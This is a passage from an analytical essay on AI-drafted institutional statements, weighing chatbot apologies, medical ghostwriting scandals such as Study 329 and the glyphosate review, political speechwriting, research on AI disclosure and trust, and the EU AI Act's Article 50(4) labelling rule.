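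Kayat said the senders couldn't "be bothered to reflect" for themselves, taking the machine wording as evidence that they hadn't. He could have been wrong, since they may have thought hard about the shooting and then asked for help with the phrasing, and Joseph didn't tell reporters how much of ChatGPT's draft survived. But readers had little else to go on. A patient who doubts a claim about phone calls can demand the log, whereas no record would show that three people at Vanderbilt had grieved. The email's generic wording probably made things worse. A person could have written an equally empty message, but without the note disclosing ChatGPT's use, fewer readers would have concluded that nobody had given it any thought.

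### Can a signature repair an apology?

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* (2025) that a chatbot's own apologies are, informally speaking, bullshit. In one of their examples, a user opened a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by saying that a wrong answer a few days earlier had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry" and understood "how frustrating it can be" before the user had said what the question was.

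Magnus and colleagues measure chatbot apologies against the philosopher Nick Smith's twelve features of a full, or "categorical", apology. A categorical apology acknowledges the facts and the particular harms, accepts responsibility and comes from the party at fault. It names the moral principles that party broke, which the victim must share, and treats the victim as a moral agent. It expresses unconditional regret, reaches the victim and commits the speaker to reform and redress. It also comes with sincere intentions and fitting emotions, such as guilt. Smith treats the list as an ideal, so an apology can lack some features and still be genuine. A rote apology, such as a bank's recorded "We apologize for the delay", is at the other extreme, and Magnus and colleagues think a chatbot's apology is no weightier.

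Their argument doesn't depend on whether chatbots can make assertions. Apologising is an act that requires the thought "I did wrong", which a system doesn't acquire by repeating other people's uses of "I". It also requires an agent that can commit itself to behaving differently. They support this second point partly by noting that many chatbots forget earlier conversations, which is less true now that many agents keep notes. But if a system performed better after an apology, that wouldn't show a change of heart.

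They also don't think it helps to pretend that a chatbot is sorry. Fintan Mallory has suggested that users treat chatbot output as assertion in a kind of make-believe. With factual claims, this pretence can lead a user to truths about the world, but with an apology it leads only to more fiction about the chatbot.

Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean indifference to truth, so the word has to be broadened to cover apologies, which are neither true nor false. Magnus and colleagues consider a broader sense, based on work by Kenny Easwaran, in which someone bullshits by apologising without caring about the moral record, meaning what was done and why it was wrong.

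The points above concern apologies with no person behind them and leave open what happens when a person adopts one. Suppose the trust discovers its mistake, and the press officer asks the model for a letter to the 43 patients. The model drafts, "We are deeply sorry for the distress this has caused, and we have taken steps to prevent it happening again." The chief executive signs the letter without reading it.

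The signature repairs part of the problem, because the letter now comes from the party at fault, accepts responsibility and reaches the people wronged. The trust has apologised, just as a judge who reads out a ruling drafted by a clerk has given the ruling. But "we have taken steps" may be another invention, like the claim about the calls. The letter may also apologise for the distress the trust caused and leave out that it told the woman, in effect, that she was safe. Smith's list excludes apologising for a small wrong in place of a larger one, and nothing in a request to apologise for distress would lead a model to mention anything worse. A chief executive who signs such a letter unread is indifferent to the moral record, so the charge of bullshit now applies to a person.

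If the chief executive first finds out what happened, decides what will change and then signs the model's wording because it says what they mean, the only remaining doubt is whether anyone feels the regret it expresses. Organisations may not have feelings, but signatories do, and people can mean words they didn't compose, as they do with printed cards. I would count the apology as repaired, though the Vanderbilt case suggests that some recipients would disagree if they knew a model had worded it. Recipients may also be harder to reassure in future. Research that Magnus and colleagues cite found that users prefer chatbot apologies with explanatory detail and empathy. A press office can now produce both in seconds, so they are poor signs of how seriously an institution takes a mistake.

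The same list applies to the two apologies at Vanderbilt. Joseph's apology admitted the fact and the poor judgement, but it came with a defence of the message. Benbow's accepted more. She called the email "a communication from my administration" although she hadn't known about it before it went out, named the harm as a failure of "personal connection and empathy", and promised a review. When the deans returned in April, she wrote that she was confident the college had dealt with the issues behind their absence. She cited the university's policy of not discussing employment matters, so students had to take the promised reform on trust.

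## What did ghostwriting in medicine and politics show?

Doctors and politicians put their names to other people's words long before language models existed. A ghostwriter writes text that appears under another person's name and gets no credit for it. The word may date from 1908, when a Nebraska newspaper, according to Anderson's *If using ChatGPT is cheating, what about ghostwriting?*, described an anonymous writer who earned $5,000 for helping a high-society woman write a book. Ghostwriting in medical journals has since led to scandals and lawsuits, while few people object when staff write a president's speeches. Both practices involve adopting a text that someone else wrote, so that alone can't explain why people condemn one and accept the other.

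### How companies got articles into medical journals

In medical ghostwriting, a drug company usually planned an article, a communications agency wrote it, and an academic doctor signed it. A doctor who signs after doing little or none of the work is called a guest author. Critics mostly don't object to the help with writing. *What Should Be Done To Tackle Ghostwriting in the Medical Literature?* (Gøtzsche, Kassirer and colleagues, 2009) notes that many journals let professional writers contribute as long as the paper acknowledges them.

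The fullest record concerns Prempro, a hormone pill that Wyeth sold to menopausal women. More than 14,000 plaintiffs sued over breast cancer, and *PLoS Medicine* and *The New York Times* persuaded the court to unseal about 1,500 documents. *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (Fugh-Berman, 2010) uses them to reconstruct how the ghostwriting worked. Fugh-Berman first saw the documents as a paid expert witness in the litigation, but she quotes them at length and anyone can read them.

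Wyeth's agency, DesignWrite, wrote the first draft of an article and sent it to Wyeth. It put Wyeth's comments into a second draft. The future "author" first saw the text at this stage, and any comments from that person went into a third draft. DesignWrite then helped submit the article to a journal and answered the reviewers' criticisms. Wyeth paid $20,000 for a review article, and later $25,000. In 2002 Wyeth's management wanted more favourable publications and asked for at least one study a month.

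The message of one ghostwritten medical paper was settled before its author was chosen. At a planning meeting in 2000, someone suggested John Eden as the author of a paper questioning whether progestins, one of the two kinds of hormone in the drug Prempro, cause breast cancer. The ghostwriter got a list of points to make, including why progestins might not be responsible. The article appeared under Eden's name in 2003. By then the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial, had shown that hormone therapy raised the risk of breast cancer and stroke and did not prevent heart disease.

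Journal articles were valuable to Wyeth because American law bars companies from promoting a drug for unapproved uses but does not count such articles as promotion. Ghostwritten reviews could therefore suggest that hormones might prevent Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and wrinkles. DesignWrite's 1997 proposal called hormone therapy "a drug in search of a disease".

Some of the named authors did real work. A DesignWrite manager told one prospective co-author, Leiblum, "we become your postdocs", and Leiblum asked whether that made her more of an editor than a writer. She then found many factual errors and refused to be an author until DesignWrite had made her changes. Another author tried and failed to have the ghostwriter listed as a co-author. But Fugh-Berman found that authors could generally revise a paper only if they kept the marketing message. Authors were also replaceable.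 When someone asked about reusing old papers, Gerald Burr of Wyeth suggested giving new authors the ghostwriter's version to modify, because Wyeth owned that draft.

Merck, which withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, worked in a similar way. About 250 documents that emerged in court concern its publications. Merck employees wrote up clinical trials, alone or with publishing companies, and then recruited outside academics, often to be listed as first or second author. For review articles, Merck's marketing staff planned the paper and hired a company to write it. The academic was commonly the only named author and was offered a fee. Of 24 articles on Vioxx trials, 22 disclosed Merck's financial support. Only 36 of 72 review articles disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or whether the author had been paid.

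Being named in these documents is not proof of ghostwriting. After Ross and colleagues analysed them in the medical journal *JAMA*, *The Rheumatologist* searched them and confirmed several examples of ghostwriting. But one doctor whose article Ross and colleagues had implicated appeared in the database only because an unrelated person had cited the doctor's work in a grant request to a different company a decade earlier.

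### Study 329

The ghostwritten reviews mostly distorted evidence by choosing what to emphasise, but a ghostwritten article can also misreport an experiment, as Study 329 shows. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, gave 275 adolescents with major depression its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil), the older drug imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. The protocol named two primary outcomes, the change in a depression score and the share of patients who responded to treatment. Paroxetine did not beat the placebo on either. In 1998 the company's medical affairs team set out to manage the release of the data "to minimize any potential negative commercial impact".

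*Industry-Sponsored Ghostwriting in Clinical Trial Reporting* (McHenry and Jureidini, 2008) traced the article's drafts through about 10,000 pages of company documents and the testimony of people involved. The company hired an agency for $17,250, under a contract requiring the first draft to go only to the company. The agency's writer, Sally Laden, worked from a synopsis because the full report ran to more than 1,400 pages. Her draft listed eight primary outcomes instead of the original two. Paroxetine did better than the placebo on four of the eight, which made it plausible to call the drug effective. When a company statistician objected that this was misleading, somebody changed the label on the eight from "primary" to "depression related". The original primary outcomes were restored only after peer review, and even then the article made one of them look positive.

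Witnesses disagreed under oath about who had written the first draft. The second author, Ryan, said that the first author, Martin Keller, had prepared it. Keller said that Laden had typed up words they had discussed. Laden said that she had written it alone and had not spoken to Keller until it was finished, and the third author backed her up. Laden said at one point that the eight outcomes "may have been my interpretation of the data", and at another that she didn't know why she had written eight. McHenry and Jureidini could not establish who was responsible.

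The named authors sent revisions over eleven drafts. But Keller wrote to Laden about an early draft, "You did a superb job with this", and enclosed "rather minor changes". McHenry and Jureidini concluded that at least ten of the listed clinicians had made no recognisable contribution to the article's content. The published version acknowledged Laden for "editorial assistance".

The outbreak release went wrong in much the same way. A writer without the underlying data made a claim that the data didn't support, and the people who reviewed the draft improved the rest of it but left that claim in. Lawyers could question Laden under oath, which they can't do with a language model, though a hospital trust that uses one can keep the prompt and the source notes.

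Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that McHenry and Jureidini disclosed their work with Baum Hedlund, the law firm that got the documents released, and that the article's authors deny it was ghostwritten. The evidence against the article's conclusion is stronger than the evidence about who wrote it. *Restoring Study 329* (2015) reanalysed the original data and found no significant benefit on any outcome named in the protocol. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on the placebo, a gap that chance could easily produce, and the paroxetine group had more suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Jureidini was one of the reanalysts, so the reanalysis was not fully independent. But Doshi's *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (2015) reports that a US Food and Drug Administration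 reviewer had already called Study 329 a failed trial in 2002.

That same year, American doctors wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents. GSK had told its sales force that the study showed "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety", although its public relations firm had privately decided that it "did not really show Paxil was effective". In 2012 the company agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting the drug for adolescents, and allegations that it had helped prepare and distribute the misleading article.

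The journal attached its first warning to the article on 30 September 2025, three weeks after a lawyer, George Murgatroyd, sued the journal's owner and publisher. The warning mentions "concerns" without specifying them. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the suit in March 2026. The journal's review was still open, and the article had not been retracted 25 years after publication.

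### How common was it?

Ghostwriting usually came to light through lawsuits, whistleblowers or academics who refused an invitation to sign, so nobody has a reliable total. *Medical Ghost-Writing* reports estimates ranging from 11% to 50% of studies. Wislar and colleagues, in the *BMJ* in 2011, surveyed corresponding authors in six leading medical journals and found that 7.9% of articles from 2008 had a ghost author, down from 11.5% in 1996, though those figures depend on authors admitting to ghost authorship.

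Comparing documents gives a much higher figure. Of 44 industry-initiated trials that Danish ethics committees approved in 1994 and 1995, 33 led to publications that left out someone who had written the protocol, analysed the statistics or written the manuscript. Most of those left out were statisticians, so this category is broader than ghostwriting, but it shows how often author lists misrepresented who had handled the data.

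Editors could occasionally identify a ghostwriter from the properties of a Microsoft Word file, which can name the person who created it. One ghostwriter was told to replace the names of drug company employees in those properties with the names of the official authors.

### The glyphosate review

In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review that found no serious health risk from glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. The review ranks in the top 0.1% of glyphosate studies by citations, according to AFP's *Ghostwriters, polo shirts, and the fall of a landmark pesticide study* (2025). Lawsuits over Roundup and cancer later made Monsanto's internal emails public. California Insider quotes one from February 2015, in which an employee suggested saving money on a new review by having Monsanto write it while outside experts "would just edit & sign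 their names so to speak". The employee added that the company had handled the 2000 paper this way.

*Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted the review in November 2025. Nestle (2026) reports that its co-editor-in-chief, Martin van den Berg, said the authors might have received undisclosed payment from Monsanto and that nobody could tell which parts its employees had written. He also objected that the review's conclusion about cancer rested only on Monsanto's own studies. He said these issues undermined the article's "academic integrity", according to ScienceAlert. The US Environmental Protection Agency says its new assessment of glyphosate will not rely on the article, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025).

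Van den Berg stressed that he was taking no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer. He withdrew the article largely because readers could not tell whose judgement it contained. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that the journal should reverse the decision. The retraction makes more sense if an article's value depends partly on three independent scientists having examined the evidence, since the review may have lacked that even if every sentence in it was correct.

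### Who may be an author, and why a model may not

*Ghostwriting* (2009), an editorial in *PLoS Medicine*, describes readers as assuming that the academics named on a paper did the work and wrote it up using their own expertise. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* calls academic authorship an assertion of intellectual responsibility. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, turns this into four conditions. An author must

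1. contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data,
2. draft the work or review it critically for important intellectual content,
3. give final approval to the version for publication, and
4. agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which includes making sure that somebody investigates and resolves questions about its accuracy or integrity.

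The committee added the accountability condition in 2013. A doctor who approves a finished draft meets only the approval condition. Leiblum's corrections might well have met the critical review condition.

A language model could come close to meeting the conditions about data and drafting, and might do more of both than some human authors. The ICMJE bars chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) reports that the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, gives a similar reason, that AI tools cannot take responsibility for a submitted paper. COPE adds that AI tools cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright because they are not legal entities. The editors adopted this rule without settling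 whether a model can make assertions, and the rule would still hold if philosophers decided that models can.

One result is that journals require authors to leave an AI drafter off the byline, although leaving off a human ghostwriter was the offence. Journals instead ask authors to disclose the use of AI and take full responsibility for the result. Brazil's research council adopted a policy in March 2026 that requires researchers to name the tool and its purpose and forbids them to present AI-generated content as human work. Xexéo points out that readers learn little from a bare statement that the authors used AI, because the tool could have checked the spelling or produced the whole argument. The phrase "editorial assistance" was just as vague in Study 329. Whether institutions outside publishing owe readers such a notice is a separate question.

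### Should guest authors be liable for fraud?

*Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting* (Stern and Lemmens, 2011) proposed using fraud law against guest authors because nobody else was punishing them. Journals earn money from drug advertisements and reprints, including reprints of ghostwritten articles. Universities are reluctant to discipline successful professors, and an inquiry might also draw attention to department heads who put their names on their juniors' papers.

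Stern and Lemmens start their argument with the form on which many journals ask authors to confirm that they meet the ICMJE's authorship criteria. Fraud requires a knowingly false statement, made to obtain something of value, that causes harm. A guest author who signs the form makes such a statement and gains a publication, which may bring grants, promotion and work as an expert witness. The journal prints an article it would otherwise have rejected, and its readers pay for it. To show that the form matters to readers, Stern and Lemmens imagine an article that opens with a notice that its lead author refuses to sign.

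Stern and Lemmens also consider the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), an American statute against organised crime that lets victims claim triple damages. It requires at least two related offences within ten years, and sending a fraudulent statement by post or email can count as one, so a guest author with two articles about the same drug might meet this requirement. If an annual subscription costs $100 and the journal prints 100 articles a year, each subscriber loses $1 on a fraudulent article. With 10,000 subscribers, damages would come to $30,000 after tripling. That is trivial for a drug company but not for a professor, and Stern and Lemmens think the combination of damages and disgrace might deter academics.

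They suggest a different charge for the companies, fraud on the court. In 1926 employees of the Hartford-Empire Company wrote an article praising the company's method of moulding glass and got the president of a glass workers' union to sign it. Hartford cited the article to obtain a patent, and later to win an appeal against a competitor, Hazel-Atlas. In 1944 the Supreme Court threw out that judgment. Hartford had argued that the article was true, and the Court replied that "Truth needs no disguise". By analogy, a drug company that cites its own ghostwritten article in court could lose the case, even if the article is accurate.

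One weakness of the proposal is that a guest author must know that the statement on the form is false, and the criteria leave room for honest disagreement. Keller's group had proposed Study 329 to the company, and Keller, Ryan and the third author, Strober, made many minor revisions to the article. Stern and Lemmens say that minor comments don't count as a contribution, but a jury would have to decide which comments were minor. Another weakness is that the wrong doctor can easily be accused, as The Rheumatologist's search shows.

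Proof is also hard to obtain. *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts* lists five other drugs whose ghostwriting documents were still under court seal. Judges may also doubt that readers have lost anything the law protects. In the Study 329 suit, which was brought under Washington, D.C.'s consumer law, Judge Robert Okun found that Murgatroyd had not plausibly alleged that the article was a consumer good or service, as that law requires. The suit doesn't refute Stern and Lemmens, because it concerned a different law and targeted the publisher instead of the authors. But it suggests that claims on behalf of readers are harder to bring than they hoped. *Ghostwriting Revisited* (2011), an editorial in the journal that published their proposal, said the suggested remedies deserved serious consideration, though its subtitle was "New Perspectives but Few Solutions in Sight".

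One could also object that the proposal punishes academics for playing a smaller part in a scheme that the company designed and paid for. Stern and Lemmens reply that companies already face far larger claims, so a few dollars per subscriber would add little, whereas nobody normally sues the academics who make the articles respectable.

The proposal does not fit institutional statements well because it depends on a signed declaration of authorship, and the hospital's chief executive never claimed to have written the outbreak release. Under fraud law, it would matter whether the statement's contents were false and who knew it. In *Janus* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the maker of a statement under securities law is whoever has ultimate authority over it.

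### Why speechwriting is mostly accepted

American presidents have employed speechwriters at least since Judson Welliver joined Warren Harding's White House in 1921. The communication scholar Ernest Bormann argued in "Ethics of Ghostwritten Speeches" (1961) that the practice could be dishonest because voters come to know a candidate through his words. If a speech reveals a quiet humour and sharp mind that belong to his staff, it deceives the audience about him.

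Bormann's argument holds only if listeners treat a speech as evidence of the speaker's own abilities. His critics can reply that listeners mostly don't, because people know that presidents have speechwriters, some of them famous. A president also speaks as the holder of an office. People want to know what the government will do, and that doesn't depend on who chose the wording. In practice, a president who wrote every speech would have little time for anything else.

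In the textbook *Ethics in Human Communication*, Richard Johannesen judges ghostwriting case by case. His questions include whether the audience knows about the ghostwriter, whether the speaker is trying to appear to have qualities they lack, how much the speaker helped write the message, and whether the speaker accepts responsibility for it. Most presidential speeches do well on these questions, but a student's application essay written by a hired writer does badly because it is supposed to show what the student can do.

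Bormann is right that voters sometimes want to judge the person, and debates and press conferences let them do so because a speechwriter can't answer for the politician. Anderson describes a similar test of a nineteenth-century sculptor, who went to court to rebut a claim that his assistant had made his works. The judge had him sculpt a bust on the spot.

### Larry Speakes's invented quotations

The case of Larry Speakes, Ronald Reagan's chief spokesman, showed the limits of this acceptance. In his 1988 memoir, *Speaking Out*, he admitted making up remarks by Reagan at the 1985 Geneva summit with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Worried that Gorbachev was getting better coverage, he had told reporters that Reagan said "the world breathes easier because we are talking here together", and newspapers and television repeated it. He also admitted attributing Secretary of State George Shultz's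 words to Reagan in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The White House condemned him, and he soon resigned from his new job at the investment bank Merrill Lynch.

Speakes defended the quotations as true to what Reagan thought, and they may have been. As Reagan's spokesman, he could have said "The president believes the world is safer because of these talks". That would have been an ordinary proxy assertion, which Reagan could have corrected or let stand. Instead, he reported that Reagan had said specific words to Gorbachev, and a spokesman's authority could not make that true. A speechwriter's line becomes the president's own when the president delivers it, but Reagan never delivered the lines Speakes attributed to him.

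Press officers have long written quotations for executives, but this is closer to speechwriting than to what Speakes did, because the executives approve the words before publication. Language models make it easier to skip the approval. When asked for a press release, a model will often add a quotation from the chief executive, who may have said nothing of the kind. If the chief executive reads and approves the quotation, it is a slightly artificial way of making a statement, but if nobody seeks that approval, the press office has done what Speakes did, perhaps without noticing.

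### Politicians with chatbots

In January 2023 the Massachusetts congressman Jake Auchincloss read the House of Representatives a short speech, written by ChatGPT, about a bill to create an American-Israeli centre for artificial intelligence. That May, the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, told parliament that ChatGPT had written part of the speech she had just given. Both politicians were giving demonstrations and revealed the source themselves, so the mild reaction is weak evidence of how people would respond to finding out later.

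The complaint in Britain is that members of parliament use chatbots without saying so. In September 2025 the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat mocked colleagues for beginning speeches with "I rise to speak", an Americanism that he blamed on ChatGPT. His objection is a version of Bormann's. An MP's speech is supposed to show that the MP has thought about the question, and voters can't tell whether an MP who reads out generated text has done so.

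People may also come to use chatbots as excuses. Anderson notes that Kristi Noem, the former US Secretary of Homeland Security, blamed her ghostwriter when her memoir wrongly said that she had met the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. David Agus, a physician, blamed his ghostwriter for plagiarism in his popular science books. The plagiarism may have been hard for Agus to spot, but Noem could have checked the claim about Kim without any research. A ghostwriter may deserve blame for inventing the meeting, but the named author still had to correct the claim.

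### Four features compared

Four features explain most of the difference in how people judge medical ghostwriting and speechwriting. AI-drafted institutional statements share some of these features with each.

| Feature | Medical ghostwriting | Political speechwriting | AI-drafted institutional statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden interest | Yes, a company's sales | Rarely | Rarely, unless an outside party shapes the draft |
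| Signatory's control | Often slight | Usually full | Full, but easy not to use |
| What the audience expects | The named author did the work | Staff probably wrote it | Staff wrote it and knew the facts |
| Whether the name vouches for evidence | Yes | Mostly for a position | Yes, when the statement reports facts |

**Hidden interest.** Doctors who read Eden's article could not know that Wyeth had chosen its message, whereas people listening to a political speech know that the politician wants their votes, and the speechwriter shares that aim. When an undeclared interest gets into a speech, people object as they do in medicine. In 2009 *The New York Times* reported that dozens of House members had put statements into the official record of the health reform debate that drew on text by lobbyists for the biotechnology company Genentech. Hospital press releases normally serve the hospital's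 interest, which readers can allow for. That would change if, for example, a supplier's model drafted the hospital's announcement of how well the supplier's own diagnostic software was working.

Study 329's investigators needed the company's approval to publish anything based on its data, whereas a chief executive can delete any sentence from an AI draft without a marketing department objecting. The risk is that nobody uses this control. Politicians have to say every word of a speech aloud, which gives them one chance to notice a sentence they don't believe, but an executive can sign a statement without reading it.

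Few people imagine that a hospital's chief executive writes its press releases, so replacing the press officer with a model seems a smaller deception than putting Keller's name on Laden's draft. But readers probably do assume that whoever wrote "all 214 exposed patients have been contacted" had some reason to think so. They also expect a personal message, such as a letter of condolence, to come from the person who signed it, so Bormann's objection is much stronger for those messages.

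Doctors took Eden's name to mean that a gynaecologist had weighed the research on breast cancer, and they prescribed accordingly. Listeners to a speech that promises a new hospital don't have to trust the speaker's reading of any data. A press release about visiting hours or a new logo is more like the speech, but one that reports how many patients the trust has reached is more like the journal article, because readers act on the figure and can't check it. The trust's chief executive could have checked it against the call log, which was in the same building, whereas many guest authors may never have had the underlying data.

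## When should an institution disclose that an AI drafted its statement?

Medical journals ask authors to disclose help from AI, but an institution that issues a press release or a policy paper has no such editor, so it usually decides for itself whether to tell readers that a language model drafted the text. If the hospital trust had disclosed this under its outbreak statement, the woman with the red wound might have rung the ward instead of concluding that she was safe.

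### Reasons to tell readers

The woman couldn't know that a model had drafted the statement unless the trust told her. A note would let her ring, wait for confirmation or look for another source. Readers say they want this information. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (Fang, Wen and Lee, 2026) cites a survey of more than 6,000 people by the journalism group Trusting News, in which 93.8% of news readers hoped that journalists would disclose their use of AI.

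Disclosure can also reveal a hidden interest. If a hospital used a supplier's AI model to draft an announcement about that supplier's product, "drafted with AI" would not be enough, and the note would have to name the supplier.

The third reason for disclosure is that writers may not be in the habit of crediting AI. Draxler and colleagues described an "AI ghostwriter effect", in which people don't feel that they own a text a model wrote for them but still declare themselves its author. Fang and colleagues report that people are also less likely to acknowledge help from a model than help from a person. If press offices behave the same way, readers will keep assuming that a person chose the words, and they will be wrong more and more often. A rule requiring disclosure would also make an institution ask its staff which AI tools they use, which would be useful in the NHS, where much of the use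 has been informal.

### Reasons not to

An institution must answer for its statement whether or not an AI drafted it, and this is the simplest objection to disclosing the AI's role. But an explanation afterwards doesn't help a reader who has to decide that evening whether to see a doctor.

A more serious objection is that readers learn little from an AI label about whether anyone checked the text. Two releases could carry the same line, "This text was generated with AI", even though a nurse had checked every figure in one against the call log and nobody had read the other. A reader who trusts both less because of the label is wrong about the first. Xexéo makes the related point that a passage can be AI-generated and fully reviewed, or can have a complete record of its prompts and still be poorly evaluated. An unlabelled release may be no safer, since a tired press officer writing without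 AI can also misread the minutes.

Labels can also shift blame to the tool. "AI-generated, may contain errors" encourages readers to blame the software for a false claim, and a hospital that had printed those words would find it easier to call the mistake "an AI error" afterwards. But "We used AI to draft this and we stand by the figures" offers no such excuse, so the objection applies only to disclaimers.

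Readers no longer learn anything from a label once it appears on almost everything. Using labels honestly also lowers people's opinion of the institutions that do it.

### What disclosure does to trust

The main evidence that disclosing AI use reduces trust comes from Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*. In thirteen experiments, people consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not. The tasks ranged from communication to analysis to art, and the actors included professors, supervisors and investment funds. Trust fell less, but still fell, among participants who liked technology and thought AI accurate. Whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory made no difference.

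Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, an account from the researchers' university, reports over 5,000 participants in total and gives the size of some of the drops in trust. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it. Softer wording, such as saying that a human had reviewed the output, did not prevent the drop.

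The experiment that comes closest to testing an official statement is in Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026). Ninety-four people imagined that they worked for a warehouse company and read a notice in which its managing director dismissed a colleague. Some were told that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the others were not told how it was drafted. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a gap of 0.46 standard deviations. With so few participants, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.8 points, although a supplementary replication found the same pattern.

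Participants who knew about ChatGPT also rated the director's way of working as less typical, and the director as less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann argue that disclosure makes the behaviour look abnormal, which makes the person seem less dedicated and less sincere. The same people rated all these qualities in one sitting, so the experiment is better evidence that trust fell than of why it fell.

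A lower rating does not show that readers believed the statement any less. One question was whether participants would be comfortable giving the director a critical task they could not monitor. Someone could answer no and still accept that the colleague had lost the job. Likewise, a patient might think less of a chief executive who uses ChatGPT and still believe the figure in the release.

It also doesn't show that readers were worse off. The people who didn't know about the AI may have trusted too much, in which case disclosure corrected a mistake. Testing this would take an experiment that included false statements and measured whether readers who knew about the AI drafting were better at spotting them. The dismissal notice couldn't test this because it gave participants no claims to judge as true or false.

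Trust fell further when a third party revealed the use of AI than when people disclosed it themselves, so the evidence doesn't show that silence is safe. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether this loss of trust will fade as AI becomes more common and perhaps more reliable.

News readers have reacted in more mixed ways. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* compared one-line notes about the use of AI in news writing with detailed ones. Trust fell only with the detailed notes. Readers checked sources more with either kind, and most with the detailed ones. About two-thirds preferred detailed notes, and most of those who preferred a single line wanted the option to see the details. In interviews, whether readers checked seemed to depend more on their interest in the topic than on their trust. A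 patient who fears an infection has good reason to be interested, so a note might well have prompted the woman to ring.

### Writers and readers disagree about when it is necessary

Institutions usually decide for themselves whether to disclose, and writers may be poor judges of what readers want to know. Fang and colleagues gave each of 727 American adults one short scenario about a text written with AI's help and asked whether disclosure was necessary, yes or no. Some participants answered as the reader and others as the writer. The scenarios also varied the purpose of the text and four features of the writing: whether the writer could have managed without AI, how much effort the writer put in, how deliberately the writer steered the model, and how much of the model's wording survived.

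Writers had 79.7% lower odds than readers of calling disclosure necessary. In terms of shares, if 80% of readers had called it necessary, about 45% of writers would have.

The figure also depends on how the writer used the AI. Fang and colleagues' statistical model lets the gap between readers and writers vary with the four features, and 79.7% is the gap when all four are low, which includes letting the AI take the lead. Deliberate steering cut readers' odds of calling disclosure necessary by about 71% but, if anything, slightly raised writers' odds. When the writer steered the AI, the coefficients add up to odds only about 5% lower for writers than for readers.

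A press officer who typed "Say that we have reached 171 of 214 patients" would probably agree with patients about whether to disclose the AI's role. One who pasted in the minutes and used the model to pick out the main point would probably see less need for disclosure than patients would, and the false claim got through in this second case.

Neither effort nor purpose made a significant difference. But the only purposes the study tested were evaluating the writer, learning and entertainment. No scenario involved an official statement, so the result does not show that people would treat a car-park notice and a letter of condolence alike.

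### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires organisations to disclose when they have used AI to generate or manipulate text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Act also exempts uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime.

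Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) confirms that the duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed other parts of the Act, including the deadlines for high-risk systems. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it left the Article 50 date in place. The only delay within Article 50 was for companies with AI systems already on the market, which had until 2 December 2026 to build in machine-readable marks. Publishers got no extra time, and a text that a model wrote in July needed a label if an organisation published it in August.

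The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) provide most of the detail. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. Under them, a text counts as published if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, which excludes private letters and internal memos. Matters of public interest include public health, public services and any economic or scientific development that people might reasonably debate. Examples of texts on such matters include a weather institute's storm warning on social media and a listed company's report to investors.

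The European Commission reads the exemption strictly. Review means "deliberate examination of the substance" by someone with relevant knowledge, and it must at least include checking the facts. Grammar corrections, quick approvals, written policies that nobody applied and checks by another AI system don't count. If staff use AI to rework the substance after sign-off, the exemption no longer applies. The institution must also make it easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them. Fines for breaking the rule can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small companies, the lower of the two limits applies.

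The invented trust is in England, and the Act applies to organisations outside the EU only when they foresee people using the output inside it, so it probably doesn't cover a release for local patients. Suppose the hospital were in Dublin. The release would be published text about public health. The medical director examined it deliberately and had the right expertise, but looked only for clinical errors, and nobody checked the number. On the Commission's reading, the hospital would probably have had to label the release, though its staff would have believed that their review exempted them.

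The rule might therefore catch very few cases like this one. A hospital that knew its review was inadequate could do the review properly, and one that didn't know this would publish without a label. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authorities, but a reader who sees no label can't tell whether a person wrote the text or reviewed a model's draft.

Under the rule, an institution can either label the text or have somebody review it and take editorial responsibility for it. An institution that labels its text is still bound by other laws and responsible for what it has asserted, although people could easily conclude from the rule that nobody is responsible for labelled text.

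### The code of practice

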